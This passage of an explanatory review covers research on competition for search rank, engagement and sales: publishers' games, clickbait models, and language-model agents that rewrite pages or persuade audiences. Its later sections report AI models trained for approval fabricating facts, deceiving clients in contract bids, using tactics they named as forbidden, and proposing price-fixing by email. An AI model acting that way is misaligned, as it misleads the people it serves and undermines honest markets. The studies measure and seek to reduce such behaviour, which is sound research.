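The linear rule keeps its guarantee only if every publisher's document goes into the answer. The potential function then has three parts, which rise as publishers move closer to the engine's own knowledge, to one another and to their original texts. If the engine relies entirely on the publishers' documents, the part for its own knowledge disappears, and nothing in the function depends on the user's question. Publishers still reach a stable state under the rule, but they get there by moving closer to each other's content.

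The guarantee fails if the engine uses only some of the documents. Dekel and colleagues demonstrate this with three publishers on a line from 0 to 1, a question at 0.5 and an engine that averages the two closest documents. One publisher is so far from the question that the engine never uses its page, but it still gets more exposure when its page is closer to the answer. When the other two documents pull the answer up to 0.6, this publisher jumps from 0 to 1. When they pull the answer down to 0.2, it jumps back. The full cycle has eight moves, each profitable for the publisher that makes it. Web-scale engines normally retrieve a small selection of pages, so the guarantee is most useful in niche subjects where an engine can draw on every publisher.

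#### Why a stable rule can serve users worse

Dekel and colleagues simulated five publishers with a drift cost of 0.5. When the closest document received all the credit, almost no run settled. Under the softmax and linear rules, every run settled if the engine used all five documents, but fewer did if it used only some of them.

The rule that almost never settled still usually gave users more relevant answers, and the cited pages matched those answers more closely. This is probably because smoother rules reward documents that are further away, so publishers have less reason to make large changes. As in the example with A and B, publishers then drift less and keep more of their payoff, while users get less of what they asked for. The exception was an engine that relied entirely on the publishers' documents, where the smoother rules gave more relevant answers.

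This seems to conflict with the earlier simulations of ordinary search, in which a steep softmax rule was better for users than winner-takes-all. Dekel and colleagues set β to 1 in their main comparison, which makes the softmax rule very gentle, though they report that their findings hold for other values. They also simulated answers as averages of points, which is not how a language model combines its sources. The safer conclusion is that stability and usefulness are separate goals. When Dekel and colleagues searched for the best rule under different priorities, winner-takes-all did best if publishers' payoffs mattered little, softmax if they mattered a lot, and the linear rule if the priorities were more balanced.

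### Asking for variety

Publishers competing for the same query tend to produce similar pages, so a platform might reward variety. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) examines two established ways of doing this. In its model, a query has several aspects (for "iphone", perhaps price and colour), and a publisher's payoff is the value users get from its document at its place in the list. Publishers face no penalty for departing from an original text.

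A ranking method called xQuAD favours documents that cover aspects of a query the higher-ranked results have missed. When the aspects are spread evenly around a centre, publishers all produce the same document. A document at the centre is partly relevant to every aspect, and it is each publisher's best choice whatever the others do. When the aspects are uneven, there may be no equilibrium, as in the paper's example of three publishers competing for a query with 75% of the interest in one aspect and 25% in another.

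Another method, xMMR, penalises a document for resembling those ranked above it. An exact copy earns nothing, so the documents in any equilibrium must differ. Such an equilibrium always exists with two publishers, but may not exist with three. Rewarding novelty can therefore stop publishers from settling on identical documents, but leave them changing their documents indefinitely.

As a fix, Reinman and colleagues propose scoring each document by exactly the value it would add for users at that place in the list. One publisher can then choose the best document overall, another the best given that choice, and so on, and no publisher gains by changing its choice. When the measure of value includes novelty, the resulting documents also differ from one another. The proof shows that an equilibrium exists, but not that publishers adjusting to one another would reach it. It also assumes publishers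 know the ranking function.

### What students and language models do

Real publishers do not know the ranking function, and their pages change for many reasons besides rank. Martinez notes that even experiments where several parties manipulate a generative engine at once do not show what equilibrium the ordinary web would reach. Researchers have therefore staged competitions where players see only the documents and their ranking, edit their own document, and then see the new ranking.

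Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025), in *CSP*, built a simulator that runs these competitions with language models. They compared the results with those of a competition in which four students competed for each of 15 queries over seven rounds. In the simulation, four copies of a small Llama model took the students' place and competed for 30 queries over 30 rounds. Each copy had its own persona, such as an English teacher or a professional editor.

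Both the students and the models appeared to copy past winners. When a new player took first place, its document increasingly resembled the previous winner's. Students in earlier competitions had done the same, which makes sense when past rankings are the only clue to what the ranking function rewards. After seven rounds, an average of 3.8 of the students' four documents were still distinct, compared with 3.75 or 3.6 for the models, depending on how the prompt presented past rankings. The gap was small, but the models' documents were also more similar to one another overall. In a five-player competition between copies of Gemma, another small model, only about half the documents were distinct by the end.

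The models shared first place more evenly than the students did. The best student in each game won 2.62 times as often as chance would predict, or about 65% of rounds, while the best model won 1.4 times as often, or about 35%. This may be because some students tried harder than others, whereas the models were copies of each other. Human judges rated the quality of the top documents between 2.3 and 2.7 out of 3 for the models and between 2.05 and 2.15 for the students. Telling the models not to copy kept more documents distinct, but it lowered quality and relevance in most rounds.

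Over the 30 rounds, the models changed their documents less and less, and they did not fall into the cycle of climbing and withdrawing. The prompt asked them to stay close to their original text, but a losing player got no reward for returning to it. That helps explain why there was no cycle, since this reward drives withdrawal in the publishers' game. The models may also have stopped editing because they could not find a better edit, in which case they had not reached an equilibrium.

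Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025) provide evidence in *RLRF* that better edits were available. They used the same kind of competition to train an agent by reinforcement learning from ranker feedback. For each of 450 queries, five copies of a model competed, and the researchers recorded the highest- and lowest-ranked documents from one round. They then trained the model to write documents more like the winner and less like the loser. Their most successful agent was based on a small Mistral model, which had been the worst of the four tested before training.

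In tests on 50 new queries, this agent faced four untrained rivals, so it would have won 20% of rounds by chance. It won 60% against a mixture of models, where the best rival won 11%, and 75% against copies of its own untrained version. The skill carried over only partly to other ranking functions. The agent won only 27% to 29% of rounds on three ranking functions it had not trained on, while a version trained on a different function won 44% to 58% on functions new to it.

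Learning what the ranking function prefers was not enough to keep an agent winning. The researchers trained another version of the agent on rankings of its own rewrites, with no competitors involved. Against mixed rivals, it won only 29% of rounds overall, falling from 50% in the first round to 22% in the last as the others caught up. The agent trained in competition won 68% of first rounds and 66% of last rounds. By then all the players were changing their documents much less, including an untrained rival that was winning only 6% of the time, so agents can evidently stop making changes while they still have something to gain.

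When the researchers added more trained agents to the same competition, the documents generally became more alike, but their scores from the ranking function did not differ significantly. Training, like the posting tool, gave agents an advantage largely because their rivals didn't have it.

The training rewarded only rank and did not penalize drift from the original text. In a separate one-round test, the researchers measured how much of each edited document the original text supported, on a scale where an unedited document scores 1. The students scored 0.79, the trained agent 0.41 and the same model without training 0.35.

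## Does competing for rank or engagement make content worse?

The ranking function in that competition scored how relevant a document looked and did not check the facts, so a player could win with claims that its original text didn't support. Every platform has some version of this problem, because it cannot measure quality directly and instead rewards a proxy for it, such as clicks, watch time or estimated relevance. Competitors then do whatever raises the proxy with the least effort, and the proxy becomes a worse guide to quality. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975.

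Competition doesn't have to make content worse, because better content often raises the proxy too. *Entry Barriers in Content Markets* (2025) points out that a contest over quality can have the same mathematics as the Tullock contest, with quality in place of the number of posts. In that case, the audience benefits from the race. Whether content gets worse depends largely on how far the proxy departs from quality and which of the two takes less effort to raise.

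On social media, low-quality news gets slightly but consistently more engagement than high-quality news. Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, analysed more than ten million posts on seven platforms, comparing each post only with others by the same user. Links to the sites experts rated lowest in quality got about 7% more likes and shares than links to those rated highest. The pattern was particularly strong on Mastodon, which lists posts chronologically, so ranking algorithms cannot be the whole explanation. The difference also seems to come more from weak engagement with well-known outlets such as The New York Times than from any special appeal of low-quality sites.

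Ranking can add to the problem. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2025) reports an audit of Twitter in which the engagement-based feed amplified emotional and hostile content compared with a chronological feed. Users said this content made them feel worse about their political opponents.

### Why clickbait and quality can rise together

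Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who invest in both quality, q, and tricks such as clickbait, b. In the simplest version:

engagement = q + b

value to the reader = q − b/t + a

creator's cost = q + c · b

Here t is the reader's tolerance for tricks, a is the value of a post that took no effort, and c is the cost of a unit of clickbait. A unit of quality costs 1, and c is always below 1. The platform shows each reader the post with the highest engagement, leaving out any with a negative value to that reader. The creator of that post earns 1, and all creators pay their costs whether or not they win.

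Clickbait is the easiest way to gain engagement, but too much of it drives readers away, so a creator who adds more must also improve the post enough to keep it worth reading. In one case of a model by Immorlica and colleagues, each unit of clickbait needs a unit of quality to offset it, so the posts with the most clickbait are also the best. They prove that clickbait and quality rise together whenever all readers have the same tolerance for clickbait and adding it takes some effort.

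No predictable choice can be an equilibrium, because a rival could always beat it by a little. The creators instead vary their effort at random. With two creators, the paper's formulas give these averages for the post that the reader sees:

| Platform ranks by | Cost of clickbait (c) | Quality | Clickbait | Engagement | Value to reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0 |
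| Engagement | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Quality | any | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Making clickbait more expensive lowers quality here. In all three rows, each creator spends 0.5 on average, so together they spend as much as the prize is worth. When clickbait is free, all that money goes into quality. When c is 0.5, a third of it goes into clickbait, because clickbait is still a cheaper way to get engagement than quality.

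Immorlica and colleagues conclude that a platform might improve quality by publishing its ranking formula, since creators would then waste less effort on working out how to game it. The argument holds only while clickbait takes less effort than quality. As c approaches 1, average quality in the example falls to 0.33, but once c passes 1, creators drop clickbait and quality returns to 0.67. A platform may therefore lower quality if it makes clickbait slightly harder to produce but still profitable.

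Under engagement ranking, readers gain nothing, because creators add clickbait until the post is barely worth reading. Even a random feed can serve readers better. Suppose a post that took no effort is worth 0.5 to the reader, and adding clickbait takes no effort either. In a random feed, creators have no reason to add clickbait or improve quality, so the reader gets 0.5 instead of nothing. Immorlica and colleagues prove that a random feed is better for readers whenever they all have the same tolerance for clickbait and effortless posts have some value. When tolerances differ, either feed can be better.

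Readers in this model can tell what a post is worth before they read it, which forces creators to pair clickbait with quality. Real readers often find out afterwards. In *An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity* (2026), telling good content from bad takes effort, and if it takes too much, readers stop being selective and low-quality content takes over. Showing the content to more people does not necessarily help. The paper suggests that generative AI may raise the effort readers need.

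Immorlica and colleagues looked for their predicted pattern in a survey that asked 1,730 Twitter users about the top tweets in their feeds. They treated an angry tone as a trick and the number of likes as a measure of quality. Angrier tweets tended to have more likes, but the rank correlation was only 0.13 in the engagement-based feed, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Likes are also a form of engagement, so anger may attract them even when a tweet is no better. The survey therefore supports the model only weakly.

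### How ranking by engagement can reduce engagement

In the table, ranking by engagement produces up to twice as much engagement as ranking by quality. But ranking by quality can produce more engagement when readers differ in how much clickbait they accept.

Suppose half the readers accept almost no clickbait (t close to 0) and the other half accept some (t = 0.5). Adding clickbait takes no effort, and a post that took no effort is worth 1 to everyone. A post full of clickbait loses the first group, while a post without it loses the second group to any rival that uses more. The two creators therefore each pick one group at random to target, and half the time they pick different groups. With less competition for each group, creators put an average of only 0.19 units of effort into quality, compared with 0.5 when the platform ranks by quality.

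Under engagement ranking, average engagement is then about 0.41 and the average quality that readers see is 0.20, compared with about 0.67 for both under quality ranking. A quarter of the time under engagement ranking, both creators cater to the tolerant readers and the others find nothing worth reading. Each creator still makes an average profit of 0.25, whereas competition reduces their profits to zero under quality ranking.

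Immorlica and colleagues prove the reversal for a large number of reader groups whose tolerances are far enough apart, and their simulations suggest that two groups are enough. So even a platform that earns money from engagement might do better by rewarding quality. But it would have to estimate quality from something other than engagement, such as readers' ratings.

### When creators specialise and when they converge

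Competition for a single query can also reduce variety, because publishers tend to copy the winner, as the students and language models did. Creators have less need to copy in a personalised feed, which serves many tastes at once, because they can win by pleasing only some of them.

*Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) works out when creators do this. It models each piece of content as an arrow, with genre as its direction and quality as its length. Each user's taste is also an arrow, and the platform shows each user the content with the best combination of quality and match to their taste. The cost of producing content is its quality raised to the power γ, so a higher γ makes costs rise more steeply with quality.

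Take two equally large groups of users with nothing in common, whose tastes are at right angles. To please both groups as much as a specialist pleases one, a creator needs an arrow √2 times as long, which costs 2^(γ/2) times as much. If γ is below 2, this is less than double the cost for double the audience, so everyone makes the same compromise content. If γ is above 2, it is more than double and creators specialise. For tastes at an angle θ to each other, Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that specialisation begins when γ passes

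2 / (1 − cos θ)

This value is 4 when the angle between the two tastes is 60 degrees, and it rises without limit as the tastes become the same. It does not depend on the number of creators. If language models made the cost of quality rise less steeply, creators would therefore have less reason to specialise.

Specialisation weakens competition, much as the split between tolerant and intolerant readers did. When all creators make the same genre, competition reduces their profits to zero. But with two creators, two users whose tastes are at right angles and γ = 4, each creator earns an average of 1 and spends 0.5, leaving a profit of 0.5. Jagadeesan and colleagues warn that weaker competition may lower quality, so more variety does not guarantee better content.

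A platform can influence the variety of content by changing how precisely it matches content to users. In *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems*, Acharya, Vangala and colleagues (2024) simulated up to 100 creators, using tastes estimated from real film ratings. The platform used a softmax rule like the one in the publishers' game. When the rule matched content so loosely that users saw almost random content, all the creators made content for the most popular taste. As the matching became more precise, creators spread out over more tastes, and both users and creators were better off.

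Under the steepest rules, competition may never settle, a drawback also found in search. Acharya and colleagues simulated 360 markets in which creators adjusted to one another. All 360 settled under the gentler softmax rules, but only 269 did when the platform always showed the best match.

Generative AI could reduce variety even on a well-matched feed, because many creators would draw on the same model. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* proves that once all creators can use such a model, the mix of content is distorted unless the model is perfectly trained, and that no payment scheme of the type it studies can fully correct the distortion. Quality may also suffer. In *Content Creation with Spillovers* (2026), creators' AI tools learn from or retrieve other people's work, so each creator can put in less effort and rely on what its rivals make. If enough creators do this,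 little good work is left to draw on.

### Twenty rounds of rewriting for an AI ranker

All these models assume creators who work out their best response. Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, tested a simpler strategy, which is to look at what the winners have in common and copy it. They used 20 queries in each of six areas: retail, video games, books, general web questions, news and debate. Each query had five to ten competing documents. The simulation repeated four stages for 20 rounds:

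1. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, ranks the documents for each query five times in shuffled order, and the simulation averages the results.
2. A statistical model compares the top 10% of documents with the rest on 25 features, such as length, headings, citations and similarity to the query. The five features that best distinguish the winners, with the winners' average on each, form the "winning profile".
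3. Each losing document has about a 29% chance of being revised. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini then edits it towards the winning profile, under instructions to keep the facts and invent nothing.
4. At the start and after every five rounds, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scores each document from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

The three models come from different developers, which reduces the risk that the judge's scores are biased toward its own style. Rank was also a reasonable stand-in for visibility. When the ranking model wrote an answer from the documents, a document it cited had outranked one it didn't cite about 85% of the time.

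Gao and colleagues then measured the rank correlation between a document's closeness to the winning profile and its quality score. A higher correlation means that documents resembling the winners are more consistently the better ones. The table shows the results at the start and after 20 rounds, averaged over five runs. The last column shows how similar the competing documents were, with 1 meaning identical.

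| Area | Link between winning profile and quality | Quality score | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 → 0.063 | 3.51 → 3.62 | 0.731 → 0.720 |
| Video games | 0.129 → 0.062 | 2.27 → 2.23 | 0.334 → 0.348 |
| Books | 0.022 → 0.004 | 3.02 → 2.84 | 0.406 → 0.419 |
| Web | 0.202 → 0.095 | 2.91 → 2.83 | 0.513 → 0.517 |
| News | 0.164 → 0.060 | 2.20 → 2.19 | 0.517 → 0.524 |
| Debate | 0.104 → 0.039 | 3.03 → 3.03 | 0.626 → 0.628 |

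The link weakened in all six areas, by an average of 0.068. Average quality across the six areas fell by only 0.03 points, with the largest drop in books and a rise in retail. The documents became only slightly more alike in five areas and slightly less alike in retail, although the H in CHASE stands for "homogenization".

The link between resembling the winners and quality was weak from the start. Averaged over the six areas, it fell from 0.12 to 0.07 in the first five rounds and then stayed between 0.05 and 0.07. In news, it was higher after 15 rounds than at the start, and then dropped sharply.

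#### What the controls can rule out

To test whether repeated rewriting alone would weaken the link, Gao and colleagues ran a version in which the rewriter aimed at randomly chosen features instead of the winners' features. The link changed by +0.001 in retail, +0.014 in debate and −0.036 in news, compared with −0.047, −0.065 and −0.104 in the main experiment. This suggests that copying the winners caused most of the weakening.

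But the comparison is noisy. At the start, before either version had rewritten anything, the link in debate was 0.104 in the main experiment and 0.009 in the control. That difference is larger than the decline the control was meant to explain, and a link of 0.009 has little room to fall. The control also covered only three areas, with three runs each. The stronger evidence for a real effect is that the link fell in all six areas of the main experiment.

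In another control, the ranking continued but nobody rewrote the documents. Gao and colleagues report only that the documents stayed equally similar, which was inevitable because the text never changed. That result therefore doesn't show whether the link would have weakened without rewriting.

#### How far the quality scores can be trusted

Three people rated 60 of the documents, and the rank correlation between their scores and the judge's was 0.58. That is reasonable agreement for comparing large groups of documents, but the judge could still be making consistent errors.

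Invented facts are the main worry. An audit by another model found fabricated material in 3.4% of 3,472 rewrites. The rate of problems did not grow over time, which Gao and colleagues take as evidence that errors were not accumulating. But the audit compared each rewrite only with the previous version, so it would have treated a fabrication from an earlier round as original content. A document that never won would be rewritten about six times in 20 rounds. If fabrications occur independently and stay in the text, nearly a fifth of such documents would contain at least one by the end. The judge was given only the query and the document, so it could easily have missed these fabrications.

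#### What real competitors would do differently

The simulated creators copied the current winners, did not anticipate their rivals' next moves, and stopped editing whenever they were winning. Agents trained in competition do better, as the ranking contests between language models showed, so they might also find easier ways to exploit a ranking function. On the other hand, the simulated creators had unusually clear information about what wins, whereas real publishers have to guess from incomplete and delayed results.

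The ranking model also stayed the same throughout. A real platform can retrain its ranking model when it notices that poor documents now resemble good ones. Retraining might restore the link between rank and quality, or it might start a new round of copying.

A platform that tracked only average quality in this simulation would have seen almost nothing wrong. But length, headings and citations had become less useful for picking out the better documents, because worse documents now had them too. The experiment did not measure the link between quality and rank, so it does not show whether the ranking model still put the better documents first.

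## Do language models trained to win audiences become less truthful?

The simulated creators in CHASE edited their pages to look more like the winners, but the language model that did the editing never changed. A developer can also train the model itself on the audience's choices, so that it becomes more likely to write the kind of text they chose. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained models this way in simulated shops, elections and social feeds, and reports that they won more sales, votes and likes but also misled their audiences more often.

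El and Zou's results give some evidence that training models for approval makes them less truthful, but El and Zou did not test whether competition is the cause. According to Language Log's *Moloch's bargain*, they took the name Moloch from a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about competition that becomes a race to the bottom. Moloch was an ancient god said to demand the sacrifice of children.

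### Training on the audience's choices

Each task starts from a real document, which is an Amazon description of an electronics product, the biography of a candidate for Congress, or a news article. El and Zou used 1,024 documents of each kind for training and another 1,024 for testing. The training had three steps:

1. The model reads a document and writes two messages about it, with some private reasoning before each. The messages are sales pitches, campaign speeches or social media posts.
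2. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, plays 20 people who see both messages. Each comments on them and picks one.
3. El and Zou fine-tune the model on the message that most of the 20 preferred, along with the reasoning behind it, and discard the other message.

In a second version, the model also learns to predict the 20 people's comments, which tell it what they liked and disliked.

El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They then had each compete against its untrained version for the simulated audience's votes, so a result of 50% means training made no difference.

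To measure harm, El and Zou asked GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, a yes-or-no question about each message. For speeches and posts, they counted any number or quantity that was not in the source as "disinformation". This definition catches a post in which one trained model raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80, but it misses an invented quotation. For sales pitches, they asked about unfair or deceptive practices. One trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description never mentioned. They also checked 100 of GPT-4o's judgements by hand and mostly agreed with them.

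### How large were the gains and the harms?

The table shows the truthfulness results. In cells with two figures, the first is for training on the audience's choices alone and the second is for training on the comments as well.

| Task and model | Contests won after training | Messages flagged before | Messages flagged after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.1% / 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.43% / 1.27% | +57% / +40% |
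| Sales, Llama | 56.3% / 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.41% / 2.60% | +6% / +14% |
| Elections, Qwen | 52.4% / 53.0% | 5.70% | 6.97% / 7.23% | +22% / +27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.2% / 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% / 6.41% | +26% / +26% |
| Social media, Qwen | 55.4% / 57.5% | 1.66% | 3.97% / 4.79% | +139% / +189% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.8% / 52.4% | 7.78% | 6.64% / 5.53% | −15% / −29% |

The most striking number in the paper's abstract is a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media. This is the increase for Qwen, which invented figures in 17 of 1,024 posts without the training and 49 with it. The same training reduced Llama's count from 80 posts to 57. Even with training, Qwen invented figures less often than Llama did with or without it.

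The abstract also pairs gains and harms from different training runs. Its 6.3% increase in sales comes from Llama trained only on choices, while the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama trained on both choices and comments. For elections, it pairs a gain from Llama with harms from Qwen. The "increase in sales" is also a share of contests, because every simulated customer had to buy one of the two products.

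A reader of Language Log's post complained about the "spurious precision" of these percentages, and the small counts support the complaint. A rough calculation that treats each message as an independent sample suggests that Qwen's rise on social media is much larger than chance would usually produce, but that each of the other rises in the table could be due to chance. El and Zou report standard deviations, but these come from running the judge three times, so they measure the judge's consistency and not how much the results would vary with new messages or a new training run.

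A second set of experiments gives an idea of that variation. El and Zou repeated the training with an audience defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, instead of by short biographies of film characters. Untrained models had learned from neither audience, so they should invent figures equally often in both sets. But untrained Qwen invented figures in 1.66% of its posts in the first set and 2.70% in the second, and untrained Llama in 7.78% and 5.86%. The difference between the two Llama figures is almost as large as the fall after training.

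With the second audience, the models' gains were as large as before or larger, but the harms were less consistent. Disinformation in campaign speeches did not change on average. On social media, three of the four trained models invented fewer figures than their untrained versions. Deceptive sales pitches increased again, by an average of 18%.

The most consistent change was in tone, which became more populist. With the first audience, phrases such as "take back" or "fight for the people" appeared in about 30% of Qwen's speeches after training, up from 27%, and in about 25% of Llama's, up from 23%. The increase was larger with the second audience. El and Zou count this language as a harm because it oversimplifies issues and divides people, but it isn't necessarily false.

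The best evidence for a general effect is that most of the changes are in the same direction. With the first audience, trained models showed more harm than their untrained versions in 18 of 20 comparisons, counting those for populism and encouragement of unsafe acts. But these comparisons are not independent, because both versions of the training are measured against the same baseline. If that baseline is unusually low, both look worse.

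### Did the falsehoods win the votes?

The falsehoods were too rare to explain most of the gains, although the word "bargain" suggests that the models won by being less honest. Even if every post with an invented figure had won all its contests instead of half, those posts would account for at most 2.4 of the 7.5 percentage points that Qwen gained when trained on comments, and 1.3 of the 5.9 points that Llama's sales pitches gained. The rest must come from changes that the judge did not flag, such as livelier wording, or from falsehoods that it missed.

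Harm also rose when training brought almost no gain. Trained Qwen's pitches won barely more than half their contests, yet slightly more of them were deceptive. El and Zou report strong correlations between gains and harms in eight of ten cases, but each case has at most three data points, one for the untrained model and one for each of the two trained models.

To test whether the gains carry over to people, they also showed participants recruited online 49 pairs of pitches, each with one by untrained Llama and one by Llama trained on comments. After removing participants who failed attention checks, they had 925 choices from 38 people. The trained model's pitch won 520 of these, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in simulation. This result is less certain than the reported p-value suggests, because each person judged about 25 pairs and the calculation treats all 925 choices as independent. Still,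 it is encouraging evidence that simulated shoppers can predict what real ones prefer. The test reveals little about deception, because at the rate in the table, only about one of the 49 trained pitches would have been flagged.

El and Zou conclude that current safeguards are fragile. Every prompt told the models to stay faithful to the source, yet they still produced some falsehoods. The experiment had no version without this instruction, so nobody can tell how many falsehoods it prevented. The audience saw only the two messages when it voted, so it could reward an invented detail without being able to check it. Instructions also failed in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, where models fine-tuned to misbehave broke rules they had been told to follow.

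### Was competition the cause?

El and Zou measured the effect of training a model for an audience's approval. Both messages compared during training came from the same model, much as a firm with no competitors might choose between two drafts of an advertisement. In the final test, the opponent was an untrained model that never changed. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a rival makes the effect worse, or whether falsehoods build up in a race to the bottom as competitors respond to each other.

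Testing whether competition makes models less truthful would require several copies of the same model, trained for equally long on the same documents. One copy would be trained on messages picked at random, to show what fine-tuning does by itself. Another would learn from an audience that sees one seller at a time and decides whether to buy. A third would compete over many rounds against a rival that is also learning. If the third copy became less truthful than the second while persuading equally well, rivalry would be the likely cause. If the two weren't equally persuasive, the difference in truthfulness might only mean that the rival had made the third copy's training more intense.

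Simulated audiences need a control too, because their opinions can shift on their own. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026) found that simulated populations became less diverse in their views even when nobody was campaigning, so it measures a campaign's effect by comparison with the same population without a campaign.

#### One persuader and no rivals

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to the second copy, in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They cite earlier studies in which training on human feedback made language models more deceptive. In their experiment, a model plays the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey and tries to convince a juror, played by another model, that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor has a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers can identify claims that have no basis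 in it. The reward depends almost entirely on how far the juror's belief moves over three exchanges.

When the juror began at a 10% probability of guilt, training raised the average shift in that probability from 0.49 to 0.86 for one small Qwen model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for another. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also fabricated more when selling a house or giving nutrition advice, tasks they had not been trained on.

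Training for approval can therefore make a model much less truthful even without a rival. The effect was far larger than the one El and Zou found, though the tasks differ and Wei and colleagues used a more intensive form of training. Honest methods, such as logical argument, were also associated with larger shifts in belief. The reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest methods, so the models learned both.

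Some of the fabrications seem to have been mistakes. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising fabricated claims, even when asked about them outside the trial. But when Wei and colleagues trained the models to spot fabrications almost perfectly, the models still misled the juror about as much as before.

Wei and colleagues also tested instructions more directly than El and Zou did. Before training, detailed guidance on which methods were acceptable reduced the number of misleading or coercive tactics by 6% in one model and 14% in the other, but the benefit faded as training continued. The models sometimes identified a tactic as forbidden in their written reasoning and used it anyway.

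Penalising each such tactic during training worked better and cut their number by more than half, but it also made the models less persuasive. The shift in the juror's belief grew by only about 27%, compared with about 75% in the smaller model without penalties. Starting from honest examples written by a stronger model improved both honesty and persuasiveness. A developer can therefore make a persuader more honest, but probably less effective, and an individual seller has little reason to accept that if its rivals do not.

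#### What a rival might add

*The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of rivalry by comparing debates between language models with and without a prompt that stressed competition. Models given the prompt praised themselves more and became inflammatory and aggressive, while those without it showed only a little exaggerated self-praise. But the study involved no training, and the models may have inferred from the prompt what kind of behaviour was expected.

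Rivalry can also protect an audience. In the mathematical model in *Timely Persuasion with Opposing Senders* (2026), a listener does at least as well with two opposing senders as with a single sender who has their combined budget. This result would apply better to elections than to shopping, where two sellers may both exaggerate without contradicting each other.

### What happens when agents face each other?

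*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents bid against each other for contracts in 50 invented business situations. Each agent knows its own abilities and costs, but the client, played by GPT-4o, sees only what the bidders say. After one session, an agent reviews what happened and rewrites its strategy. The researchers tested six models, including GPT-5, and changed only the agents' instructions, without retraining any model.

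When the instructions did not mention deception, GPT-5 won 48% of contracts after the revision, up from 6%, and made deceptive claims in 78% of its turns, up from 64%. All six models deceived in more of their turns after the revision. But they had told at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of sessions before they revised anything, so their dishonesty did not begin with competition.

Ying and colleagues conclude that deception is an "evolutionarily stable" strategy, meaning roughly that other agents will not displace those that deceive. A single revision is too short a test of that. Their results are also mixed. When they steered the revision towards honesty, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract and deceived in fewer of its turns, but it made more than five deceptive claims per session, compared with under four after an unguided revision.

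In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) followed agents for much longer. Language models, typically four at a time, ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year and could email each other. Across 20 runs with 13 models, 12.6% of 2,583 emails contained false claims, manipulation, threats or proposals to fix prices. False claims made up about 65% of these. The agents' instructions did not mention deception or collusion.

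An agent that had recently received a bad email had about 65% higher odds of sending one back. This could in principle cause escalation, but the overall odds of a bad email fell by about 10% with every simulated month. Li and colleagues suggest that agents may test each other early on and then settle into a routine, though they could not confirm this.

Many of the false claims again looked careless. The sender could have checked each of the 137 false statements about payments against its own bank record. The study is also limited as evidence about competition for attention, because the emails went to rivals instead of customers and the comparison with businesses run alone covered profit but not honesty.

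### Larger models and better-informed audiences

The models El and Zou trained are far smaller than the leading ones, but size alone does not seem to solve the problem. The bidding agents included some of the largest models of 2025. In the vending businesses, how well a model performed when working alone was almost unrelated to how often it sent bad emails. Wei and colleagues also cite a simulated business in which Claude Opus 5, released in 2026, used dishonest or coercive tactics to get better prices from suppliers. None of these experiments trained a large model on an audience's choices, so they do not show how much such training would change one. El and Zou trained GPT-4o-mini to win over shoppers and social media users, but OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected their election task as unsafe.

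It is also uncertain how well simulated audiences stand in for real ones. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) compared simulated users with an earlier study and found effects in the same direction but of a different size. One reason may be that people scroll through a feed, while a language model reads it as a single block of text. El and Zou reply that the difference will matter less if AI assistants do more of people's shopping, because the audience will then be a language model.

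El and Zou's audience also had no memory of earlier dealings with sellers, so no seller lost customers by misleading them. Audience members had to buy, whereas readers in the clickbait model could decline. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may know enough to punish fabrications.

Hong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *The User Asks, Platforms Compete*, simulated six shopping platforms that each recommend a product to a customer's AI assistant, which ranks the offers. Two platforms emphasised evidence and limitations, two gave a balanced account, and two exaggerated by stressing the positives without inventing facts. The two that exaggerated made a third of the offers but won between 73% and 78% of the top places.

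Hong and colleagues then gave the assistant a record of whether each platform's earlier claims had matched the customer's experience. The exaggerators' share of top places fell to between 36% and 41%, and the rate at which customers bought the product known to suit them rose by about six percentage points. The platforms never changed their style, but sellers trained against an assistant with a memory might become more honest, or might learn to exaggerate in ways that customers' reviews do not reveal.

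## Can pricing agents keep prices high without an agreement?

Sellers compete on price as well as on what they say, and the worry with prices is that agents will compete too little. The two humidifier sellers could both stay at $50 because each expects a price cut to start a price war. How well this threat deters cuts depends on how many sellers there are, how much they value future profit, and how quickly they notice a cut.

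### How patient must sellers be?

Economists measure patience with the discount factor, δ, which also appears in the Q-learning rule. It is the value today of a dollar of profit earned one round later. Suppose n sellers offer exactly the same product, and everyone buys from the cheapest. If they all charge the price a monopolist would choose, together they earn M per round, or M/n each. A seller that undercuts the rest by a cent takes the whole market and earns almost M for one round. From the next round on, its rivals sell at cost, so no seller makes a profit.

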